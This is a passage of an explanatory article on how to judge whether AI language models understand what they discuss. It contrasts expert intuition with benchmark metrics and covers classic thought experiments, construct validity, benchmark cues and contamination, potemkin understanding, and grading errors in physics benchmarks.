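# Expert Intuition and Formal Metrics in Judging Whether AI Systems Understand

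## What is being judged, and the two ways of judging it

Machine understanding is the question of whether, and in what sense, an artificial system grasps the subjects it deals with. Philosophers have argued about it since the first electronic computers. It became a practical matter with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers make these models by training a very large network of adjustable numbers to predict missing words in an enormous body of text, and then to follow instructions. The finished models write fluently about medicine, law and physics, and hospitals, law firms and laboratories have to decide how far to rely on them. People often frame that decision as a question of whether the model understands a case or only produces the sort of sentences that people write about such cases.

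People judging whether an AI system understands something usually have two kinds of evidence. One is expert intuition, also called holistic judgment, which is an overall verdict that an expert reaches without applying a stated rule to the evidence. For example, a physicist who has used a chatbot in research for a month might tell a colleague that "it really gets superconductors." The other is a formal metric, a number produced by a fixed procedure. The most common example is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If a model scores 71% on a benchmark of 200 physics problems, a grader (a person or another program) has compared each response with the reference answer, the one the benchmark treats as correct, and marked 142 responses correct.

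### Collecting evidence and combining it

Judging involves two separate jobs, supplying the evidence and combining it into a conclusion, and an expert can do either. The distinction comes from psychology, where Paul Meehl had been comparing experts with formulas since the 1950s. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe two ways of turning data about a person into a prediction. In clinical combination, someone weighs the evidence in their head, perhaps after talking it over with colleagues. In mechanical combination, a fixed rule or equation is used instead. The data might include test results, life history and interviewers' ratings, so an expert's impression can be one of the inputs to the formula.

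Applied to an AI model, this gives four arrangements.

| | An expert weighs the evidence | A fixed rule weighs the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An expert collects it | A physicist questions the model for an afternoon and gives a verdict | Five physicists each rate fifty of the model's answers from 1 to 5, and a formula averages the ratings |
| A fixed procedure collects it | A physicist reads the model's scores on a dozen benchmarks and gives a verdict | A website averages the dozen scores into one index and ranks models by it |

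Arguments about "experts versus benchmarks" usually compare an expert's afternoon of questioning with a website's benchmark index. These differ both in how evidence is collected and in how it is combined. If the index turns out to be the better guide, the reason may be that standard questions are better than improvised ones, or that the formula weighs answers more consistently than a person does, and the remedy depends on which. A physicist who is good at spotting an odd step in a derivation, but bad at deciding how much weight to give forty of them, should keep collecting the evidence but use a rule to weigh it.

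### Four things "understands" can mean

None of this helps if the physicist and the website are measuring different things. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort the possible meanings of the claim that an AI system understands by what would make it true: what the system can do, what it has inside, how it came to be that way, or what it experiences.

Two toy programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time show the difference between treating test performance as understanding itself and treating it as only a sign of understanding. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances for certain times. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, so two seconds gives about 19.6 metres. Because the formula ignores air resistance, it is slightly off for real objects. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION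 gets 76%. Someone who holds the first view will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who holds the second can agree on all the facts but look inside the programs, find a list in LOOK-UP and the relation between time and distance in EQUATION, and conclude that EQUATION understands better.

The ability sense does not necessarily favor LOOK-UP. LOOK-UP has nothing to return for a time that isn't in the table, so if "ability" means success across varied tasks, including ones the builders did not prepare for, that sense favors EQUATION too. The 83% figure was accurate but a poor guide to understanding in either sense. The internal-model sense is hard to apply because people can rarely inspect a large network as easily as they can read a formula. An internal model that doesn't affect the answers would also hardly count as understanding. Chen and colleagues compare this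 case to a student whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it.

Understanding also requires that the meanings connect to the world. An image classifier may sort pictures into "class 949", and this class is about strawberries because the people who labelled the training pictures were looking at strawberries. Some philosophers argue that language models get the same sort of connection second-hand, through the people who wrote their training text. Others say that a real connection requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate.

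Conscious comprehension is the most demanding sense of "understanding". A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the daughter hasn't experienced it, not that she doesn't know the word. Whether understanding in general requires such experience is disputed, and people's feeling of having understood something is an unreliable guide to whether they have. There is no accepted method for measuring experience in a machine.

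### Three thought experiments

Three imaginary cases have shaped the debate, and they are useful for finding out which sense a person has in mind.

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question of whether machines can think, but almost immediately replaced it with a game. He thought it absurd to answer the question from the ordinary use of the words, since that would mean settling it by opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

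If a machine wins Turing's imitation game, that is some evidence that it understands in the ability sense, although five minutes of chat is a small sample. Turing also described a harder test, the viva voce, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imaginary candidate has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day, and explains why "a winter's day" would scan just as well but wouldn't work. A win is indirect evidence of an internal model, but no evidence of a connection to the world, because Turing chose typed messages to keep the players' bodies out of the test. On consciousness, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had demanded a machine that wrote sonnets because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the extreme form of this view, nobody could be sure that other people think either.

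Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a computer could perform perfectly without understanding anything. His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, it could answer that he had not eaten it. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and hands out answers that native speakers cannot tell from their own. He is doing what the computer does, yet he does not understand the Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself to produce understanding.

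The best-known reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle responded by having the man memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that nothing in the system lies outside him. The man still has no idea that the story is about hamburgers. Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the camera would only give the man more symbols he couldn't read. Others objected that behaviour is all we have to go on with other people too. Searle answered that his argument was about what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out whether they do.

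In the ability sense, the room understands Chinese, but the man without his rulebook does not. In the internal-model sense, whether the room understands depends on what the rulebook contains. Schank's program held a representation of what people know about restaurants, and someone could reasonably call that a crude understanding. Searle would disagree, because the symbols mean nothing to whoever manipulates them. He also denies that the robot understands, even though it is causally connected to the world, so he requires more than that connection. He calls what is missing intentionality, the property of being about something. Chen and colleagues suggest that consciousness may also be part of why people say that only the Chinese speaker understands, since the speaker plausibly has an experience that the man in the room lacks.

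Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, replaces the rulebook with a simple lookup. He imagines programmers listing every hour-long typed conversation between two parties in which at least one of them talks sense. The list is finite because only finitely many strings can be typed in an hour. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It can answer sensibly whatever anyone types, but in Block's words it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence in its answers is the programmers'. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

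If understanding is only the capacity to respond sensibly for an hour, this machine understands, a result that was meant to refute the definition. The machine has no internal model of anything it discusses. It has a real but weak connection to the world, because people who knew the world wrote its lines, much as real measurements filled LOOK-UP's table. This suggests that a causal history is not sufficient for understanding. Nobody has any reason to think the machine is conscious. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the lesson drawn from this example, arguing that the machine's use of language is enough to reveal its lack of intelligence and that its inner process is irrelevant.

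The full table would be enormous. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of a hundred sentences then has (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition. That is fair, but it also means the machine should worry a practical judge less than it worries a philosopher. Nobody can build the full table, so a real system that answers enough new questions must be doing something besides retrieval. Someone could, however, build a hybrid that combines a modest store of ready-made exchanges with some tricks, and Block sketches one himself. It would do very well on questions that resemble its store.

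### Where researchers stand

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the kind of opinion poll that Turing thought absurd. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), they surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, and 67% agreed for models also trained on images or other kinds of data. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands. So some researchers seem to think that a model could learn to understand language from text alone, but that text-only tests couldn't measure how well it understands.

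The 51% figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from 327 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. (Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, give the base as 480, which is everyone who completed the survey.) Americans were heavily overrepresented, and 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. More important here, the survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever meaning they thought the field should adopt. Two respondents could therefore agree on all the facts but answer differently because one was thinking of abilities and the other of consciousness. Yet only 3–5% called any of these questions ill-posed.

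Mitchell and Krakauer describe the two camps' arguments at that time. Those who granted understanding pointed to the quality of the text and to benchmark scores. Some added that meaning comes from the roles words play in relation to one another, which a model can learn from text alone. Their opponents said that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning, since a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt one. On this view, people who see understanding are falling for the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled its users. Mitchell and Krakauer also allow a third possibility, that large-scale statistical correlation amounts to a new, nonhuman mode of understanding.

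Since 2022, the models have changed much more than the positions have. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that language models "appear to possess some understanding of language", but did not endorse any one account of what that understanding is. On the sceptical side, Melanie Mitchell told the NeurIPS 2025 conference, in a talk published as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, that a model's benchmark performance rarely predicts what it can do in the real world. Most studies report only accuracy, without checking whether the model gives the same answer twice or how it reached that answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a conversation that covers recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics, Mitchell still argues that adequate methods for measuring machine cognition do not exist.

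Konigsberg (2026) goes further in *Beyond Behavior*, arguing that better benchmarks won't help because any benchmark shows only that a system produces correct outputs, whereas "it reasons" and "it understands" are claims about the process behind them. In Konigsberg's view, AI evaluation still rests on Turing's assumption that behaviour is enough evidence, and it needs a change like the one in psychology in the late 1950s, when psychologists began to treat inner processes as a proper subject again. Konigsberg would keep behavioural evidence and add to it.

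This seems right, but it slightly understates what behaviour can show. Behaviour can rule out some mechanisms, though it can't identify which of the remaining ones a system uses. LOOK-UP fails when given a time that isn't in its table, and a system that proves a theorem nobody had proved before did not look the proof up.

### The missing criterion

If one expert says that a model understands and another says that it doesn't, we need something to compare their judgments with before we can call either one accurate. Psychologists call this the criterion, a later outcome that someone observes independently of the judgment. For example, when a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, the criterion is whether it rains the next day. After a few hundred days of forecasts, anyone can work out how good the forecaster is.

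"Understands" has no agreed criterion, and no later event will settle whether a model understood. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing over whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has decoded features of anxiety from inside the network, another has excellent benchmark results, a third knows the system's training history, and the fourth has a theory about what the system does or doesn't experience. Even if each is right about their own evidence, they will talk past one another.

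A benchmark score doesn't fill the gap, although people often use it as if it did. Construct validity is the question of whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure, and for understanding, that question is a large part of what the two camps disagree about. If a system impresses a physicist but scores low on a benchmark, neither judgment shows that the other is wrong.

The claim that an AI system understands has no criteria by which to test it, so whoever makes the claim must derive predictions from it that are specific enough to turn out false. A third person can then compare how often experts and formulas predict the same outcomes correctly. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) takes a somewhat similar approach, proposing a framework of questions, answers and explanations that users vary to suit the kind of understanding that interests them.

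The natural objection is that whether a machine will solve forty problems is a different question from whether it understands, since the Chinese Room could solve all forty without understanding them. Asking about the problems instead looks like the substitution Turing made when he replaced "Can machines think?" with the imitation game.

If the question was about consciousness, the objection is correct. A person who means conscious comprehension should say so and should not expect a verdict. The objection is much weaker for the other senses of understanding. Predictions test a claim of understanding without defining it. A success supports the claim and a failure counts against it, but the claim can still mean more than all its predictions combined. The predictions can also concern a system's internal workings rather than its outputs, which answers much of Konigsberg's complaint. Chen and colleagues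 describe a language model trained on legal sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and researchers were able to recover the state of the board from its internal activity. Chen and colleagues also describe a system that had learned from taxi routes and predicted routes well, but the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets, which disproved the claim that it had an accurate internal map.

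The purpose of the claim also matters. The head of a laboratory who hears that a model understands the subject probably wants to know whether to give it a calculation. If two colleagues disagree about whether to use the word "understands" but agree on every prediction, their disagreement makes no difference to what the head of the laboratory does. But someone choosing an AI companion after a bereavement may care whether it experiences grief, which the predictions don't cover.

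### An example from physics

After using a chatbot for some months, a physicist might claim that "it understands condensed matter physics". Condensed matter physics is the study of what large numbers of atoms do together, as in magnets, semiconductors and superconductors.

Chen and colleagues recommend first specifying the system and the target. The system might be one version of the model alone, the model with web search and a calculator, or the model combined with a physicist who rephrases the question whenever an answer goes wrong. People who have worked with a model for months may well be describing the model combined with a physicist without noticing. A fully specified claim might be that the model alone understands magnetism and superconductivity at the level of a first graduate course, where "understands" means ability plus an internal model. Five predictions might follow from this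 claim, with thresholds that are only for illustration.

1. Specialists write forty new problems, each of which changes one condition in a standard problem. The model's share of correct answers falls by no more than five percentage points. One of the forty could concern a magnet whose atoms point either up or down and whose energy is lowest when neighbours point opposite ways. On a square grid the atoms settle into a checkerboard at low temperature. On a triangular grid three atoms that are all neighbours cannot all be opposite, and no such pattern forms. A model that goes by resemblance will answer "checkerboard" both times.

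2. Asked what would happen if something were different, the model gives the right direction of change in at least 45 cases out of 50. If heavier isotopes replace the atoms in a piece of mercury, for instance, the temperature at which it becomes superconducting should drop slightly. Some philosophers regard answering questions of this kind as the core of understanding.

3. Physicists give the model twenty derivations and plant a mistake in ten of them. It locates at least eight of the mistakes and objects to no more than one of the sound derivations.

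4. Laboratories supply thirty measurements that they have not yet released, such as whether the electrical resistance of a sample rose or fell under pressure. The model predicts the results better than a group of doctoral students does, and better than the simple rule "same as the most similar material in print".

5. Researchers with access to the network can tell from its internal activity, before it has written an answer, whether the material in the problem is in a magnetically ordered state. When they alter that activity, the answer changes to match.

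The unpublished measurements are the strongest test of ability, because the model's answers are checked against what happens in nature and retrieval alone would do no better than the simple rule. The prediction about internal activity is the only one that bears directly on whether the system has an internal model. Its second half is needed because a pattern that researchers can read but that has no effect on the answers would not count as understanding on any account. Only people with access to the model's internals can test this prediction, so an outsider may have to leave that part of the claim open.

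Before anyone runs the tests, the physicist should accept the list, the graders and an audited set of reference answers, and should say which failures would lead to withdrawing the claim. Partial success is the most likely result. Suppose the model handles the altered problems, the what-if questions and the planted mistakes, but does no better than the simple rule on the unpublished measurements. The physicist should then narrow the claim to something like "it understands textbook magnetism and superconductivity". The physicist may still feel that the model understands more than that, and can try to say what else it should then be able to do.

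## Checking whether a high score overstates understanding

If a model scores 90% on a physics benchmark, the conclusion that it understands physics is an interpretation of the score, and that interpretation can be wrong even if every answer was graded correctly.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out how to check such interpretations of test scores. Psychologists often judged a test by how well it predicted a criterion. For example, a block-arranging test is useful to an employer if it predicts who will do the job well, even though the employer doesn't care about arranging blocks. This approach doesn't work for anxiety, which, like understanding, has no single adequate criterion.

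In Cronbach and Meehl's example, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. A psychologist proposes that the test measures proneness to anxiety. But it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also mind failing. To find out, the psychologist looks for results that the two explanations predict differently. If the scores are unrelated to the students' career aims but agree with their friends' ratings of how tense they are, the ambition explanation becomes less plausible. Cronbach and Meehl thought this process could rule out rival interpretations but never prove one correct. An interpretation stands only as long as its predictions keep coming true.

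A high benchmark score has three main possible explanations other than understanding. The questions may contain cues that give away the answers, the training data may have included the answers, or the test may catch only the mistakes that people make.

### Cues in the questions

The best-known case of cues is old but shows the method well. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was tested on a benchmark of short arguments. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the system has to pick the assumption that connects them. For the argument "it is raining, so you should take an umbrella", the right choice is "it is bad to get wet" and the wrong one is "it is good to get wet". People without training averaged 80%, and BERT's best run reached 77%. This surprised Niven and Kao (2019, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*) because nobody had given BERT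 the everyday knowledge that the arguments rely on.

"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" reports that the word "not" appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones. In 64% of the items, only one of the two options contained "not", and that option was correct 61% of the time. Someone who chose it in those items and guessed in the rest would score about 57% (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). This rule hardly worked on the test set, so BERT must have combined many such cues.

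Niven and Kao then trained and tested BERT on the two options alone, and its best run still scored 71%. Adding the reasons gained four points and adding the claims gained two, which together account for the missing six points. That sum isn't very convincing by itself because it combines the best results of separate runs. Their next experiment is much stronger. For every item, they made a twin with the claim reversed, so that the other option became correct. Each option was now right once and wrong once, so its wording could no longer help. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

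*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the benchmark, concluded that models could not solve an item by looking at its words or phrases. But the paper's own experiments hinted otherwise, because its models also dropped to guessing when reversed arguments were added to the training data.

Newer models are far more capable than BERT, but superficial features can still change their scores. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes an experiment on eleven language models in which reordering the multiple-choice options affected performance.

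### Exposure to the answers

Most benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data. This is called contamination. Cronbach and Meehl considered a similar problem with coaching: a test can still be a good measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but it is a poor one if coaching improves only the score. By the same reasoning, training on physics problems doesn't invalidate a physics benchmark as long as the model also gets better at physics problems it hasn't seen.

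*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, increasingly reflected training on the projects the tasks came from. An obvious defence is to keep test questions secret. The paper's own study of 60 benchmarks found that secrecy made no detectable difference to how soon the leading models' scores bunched together. This is weak evidence against secrecy, because only four of the benchmarks were private and bunching is not a direct measure of leaked answers.

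Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. To calculate their index, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected error in that gap to get R, then compute exp(−R²). A result near 1 means that the gap is much smaller than its expected error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation.

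The exact value of the index depends heavily on the number of questions used to calculate the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if a test had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%. Treating the 400 questions as 20 gives an index of about 0.93, and using all 400 gives about 0.24. When they tried the real counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the ranking changed little.

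A saturated benchmark may still be a good test. If it measures a well-defined skill and the leading models all score near 100%, they may have mastered that skill. But the index can be just as high when they all score 60%, and then none of them has mastered it. Either way, a lead of one or two points on such a benchmark is no reason to say that one model understands more than another. This situation is common, because new benchmarks are now "created and solved with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

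### Potemkin understanding

A test without cues or leaks can still mislead, because it was designed to catch human mistakes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. In its opening example, GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it agreed that the word didn't rhyme. A person who could give that explanation would be very unlikely to make that mistake.

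Let 𝒳 be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f: 𝒳 → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to the strings it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. Only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and F_l is the set that a language model might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that rules out every human misunderstanding: if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

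As a toy example, suppose people make only two mistakes about haiku, which have three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three-line poem counts.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about snow | 5-8-5 poem about snow | 5-7-5 poem that mentions a Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f\*) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Human mistake: 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
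| Human mistake: any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model's mistake: 5-7-5, but never with a day of the week | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An examiner can test a person's understanding with only the 5-8-5 poem, which makes that poem a keystone set. People with either of the two mistaken interpretations would accept it, so anyone who rejects it must have the correct one. The model also rejects it and passes, but it is wrong about the Tuesday poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. The model's interpretation f agrees with the correct interpretation f\* on every string in the keystone set S, but f ≠ f\*. Each string that the model gets wrong is a potemkin.

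A human exam is guaranteed to work on models if F_l = F_h. When a model passes, its f agrees with f\* throughout S. If F_l = F_h, this f is also in F_h, so f = f\* by the definition of a keystone set. Without the assumption, the last step fails because the definition covers only members of F_h.

Mancoridis and colleagues go further and say that such exams are valid *only* if models misunderstand as people do. That is slightly too strong, because an exam could also expose a misunderstanding that no person would have. Strictly, the exam is valid if no wrong interpretation in F_l agrees with f\* on all of S. But nobody has a list of F_l, and examiners choose questions with human mistakes in mind, so the only general reason to trust the exam would be that models misunderstand as people do. A score of 95% still predicts about 95% on further questions of the same kind, but it may not predict anything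 else we would expect of a person with that score.

### How often models failed to apply what they could define

To measure how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The models then had to use the concepts by deciding whether something was an example, writing an example that met given conditions, and editing a text so that it became or stopped being an example. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples, and some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training ended.

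| Task, after a correct definition | Published potemkin rate | Range across models | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 | 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 | 40% |

A model that guesses between "yes" and "no" on the classification task is right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to give guessing a score of 1. The published rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were wrong 27.5% of the time and right 72.5%.

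*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger, and prints a table with all three columns halved. The complaint is reasonable for classification, where a reader could take 0.55 for the share of wrong answers. But halving the other two columns seems to be a mistake. According to its description, the original table scales only the classification values, and the published error margins fit that. Each model wrote about 32 examples, which gives an unscaled rate of 0.43 a standard error of about 0.09, the same as the printed value. So the models did fail about 40% of the time when generating and editing.

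The critique's main objection, which is more serious, is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either. The study had no human comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the 27.5% is specific to machines. Some of it may reflect debatable answers. For the psychology items, hired behavioural scientists judged which biases appeared in forty posts from a Reddit thread where people ask whether they are overreacting, and probably not everyone would agree with their judgments.

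Mancoridis and colleagues have two partial answers. They print examples of failures that no competent person would make, which are persuasive for the rhymes but don't show how often such failures occur. They also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions, which suggests that a longer exam of the same type wouldn't solve the problem. Even the critic doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time. The objection therefore weakens the claim that these errors are inhuman, but not the practical finding that a good definition from these models was a poor guide to whether they could use the concept.

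### Whether the answers fit together

A model could misapply a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, or because it has no settled idea of it. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a fresh conversation whether that answer was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases (the published score, 0.64, is double this rate, as before). o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, contradicted itself in under 2%.

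In a second test, the models had to write new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. One model correctly said that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, then marked this answer wrong. When an answer and its grade disagree, one of them must be wrong. The test misses errors that a model repeats when grading, so Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound. The overall disagreement rate was 31%. The test can't distinguish a misunderstanding from a careless slip, though, and o3-mini did no better than average on it.

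Keyon Vafa, who co-led that study, has applied the same idea to whole systems of facts. Vafa judges understanding by whether a system has a reliable world model, a stable internal picture it can use in unfamiliar conditions. The clearest example is the taxi-route model mentioned earlier. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, 99% of its directions around Manhattan were accurate, but the map Vafa's team reconstructed from them had invented roads, jumps across Central Park and diagonal streets through the grid.

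The reconstruction works because the streets leading out of a corner on a real map are the same whichever way you arrived. This model's answers implied different street maps of Manhattan depending on whether a route turned right or left. A benchmark that scored each route separately could not have found this inconsistency. Because the model was built for the experiment and is much simpler than a chatbot, the result shows that near-perfect answers can come without a coherent map, but not how often that happens in the models people use.

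### What newer models score

All seven models in the potemkin benchmark are now obsolete. There seems to be no published rerun on the models of late 2026, though several studies come close to one.

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a falsified version of each. For example, they removed "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. Most models caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones, whereas the researchers had expected them to recognise the correct definitions and miss the subtle errors. A test made up only of false definitions would have given these models high marks for rejecting definitions too readily. The prompt may have encouraged this, because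 it didn't say which standard to apply and, as printed, has a slot for the definition but none for the term. A human expert might also reject a definition under those conditions.

The formal argument depends on whether models' mistakes resemble people's, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment in which 142 people and 46 models answered questions about everyday cause and effect. Small changes in wording led both groups to make errors, and those errors followed similar patterns. But the most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, outperformed the people and matched human answers less closely.

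The newest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which uses 544 easy problems written by researchers at Google, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The problems come in 136 families of four near-identical versions. Kelly and colleagues gave each problem six times to 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They estimated from the results how often a model would get all four versions in a family right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

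| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Requiring sixteen correct answers out of sixteen is a harsh standard. People who tried the original version of each problem got 90.8% right, and someone who made random errors at that rate would get all sixteen right only about 21% of the time. The problems were also chosen because at least one of several earlier models had failed them, so we can't use the table to estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

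People did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 types of problem, human and model accuracy were correlated at −0.64. Selecting problems that models fail may have exaggerated this pattern, but it is still hard to reconcile with F_l = F_h. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, so many of these failures involve vision rather than concepts. Another 8% were closer to BERT's problem, in that the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a well-known puzzle after someone had changed the key detail.

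These results also expose a difficulty in the potemkin framework, which treats a model as having one fixed interpretation f. A model that had misunderstood a type of problem should fail most versions in that family, but when one of the top twelve models failed any version, it usually failed only one of the four. About half of the shortfall in the strict scores came from problems that a model got right only some of the time. For those problems, a model has a probability of answering correctly rather than a single f, and it may be better to ask how often it gets them right than whether it understands them.

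### Checks to run on a high score

Someone shown a high score can test rival explanations for it directly, and most of the checks require only access to the model and some new questions.

| Check | Result that counts against the score | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model the answer options without the question | It still beats guessing, so the options contain cues or the model has seen them before | It falls to chance, so the options alone don't give the answers away |
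| Change one condition so that the right answer changes | It gives the old answer, so it is recognising the question | It gives the new answer, so cues and memorised answers explain less of the score |
| Write equally hard questions after the model's training has ended | Its score falls, so exposure to the old questions probably raised it | Its score holds, so exposure is an unlikely explanation |
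| Repeat each question several times, in several wordings | Its answers vary between tries, or one wording always fails | The score reflects a stable ability on questions of this kind |
| Ask for a definition, then an application, and give people the same tasks | It fails where people with equally good definitions succeed, so its definitions are potemkins | For this concept, a definition is as good a sign in the model as in people |
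| Reach the same situation by two routes and ask what follows | The answers conflict, so they don't come from one coherent picture | One coherent picture remains possible |

If a system answers 100 old questions and 100 new ones, a fall in its score from 90% to 80% is about two standard errors, so a smaller fall could easily be luck. The new questions may also be harder. The simplest way to find out is to give both sets to a few people who know the subject.

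If there is time for only one check, the best is probably to change a condition in each problem. This detects reliance on both cues and memorised answers, and an expert can do it without knowing how the model was trained. A physicist could take twenty benchmark problems that the model got right and alter each one, as in the earlier example of the square and triangular grids. If the model gets eighteen of the altered problems right, neither cues nor memory explains its score well. If it gets nine right and gives the original answer to most of the rest, the score mainly measured how familiar the problems were.

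## Checking whether a low score understates understanding

By mid-2026, published scores suggested that the leading AI models were poor at advanced physics. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, scored 32.3% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, and 47.3% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of the graduate-level benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Yet physicists who used such models in their research reported that they were very capable. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) investigated this mismatch. The team, led from Yale, asked physicists to re-examine questions from six benchmarks and found that most of the answers marked wrong were not the model's fault.

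### Three reasons for a wrong mark

Ansari and colleagues sorted the failures into three kinds. In a model error, the question is sound and the reference answer is correct, but the model answers incorrectly. In a grader error, the model's answer is correct but the grader rejects it. In a benchmark error, the question or the reference answer is defective, so the mark is not evidence about the model.

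An automatic grader can mark a correct answer wrong, as happened with one problem in the PHYBench benchmark. Three identical balls sit on a smooth surface, touching one another, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top and pushes them apart. Each ball has weight P, and the problem asks for the tension T in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered T = P/(3√6), and the reference answer was T = √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second. But PHYBench's grader counts the edits needed to turn one expression into the other, and it gave the answer a score of zero.

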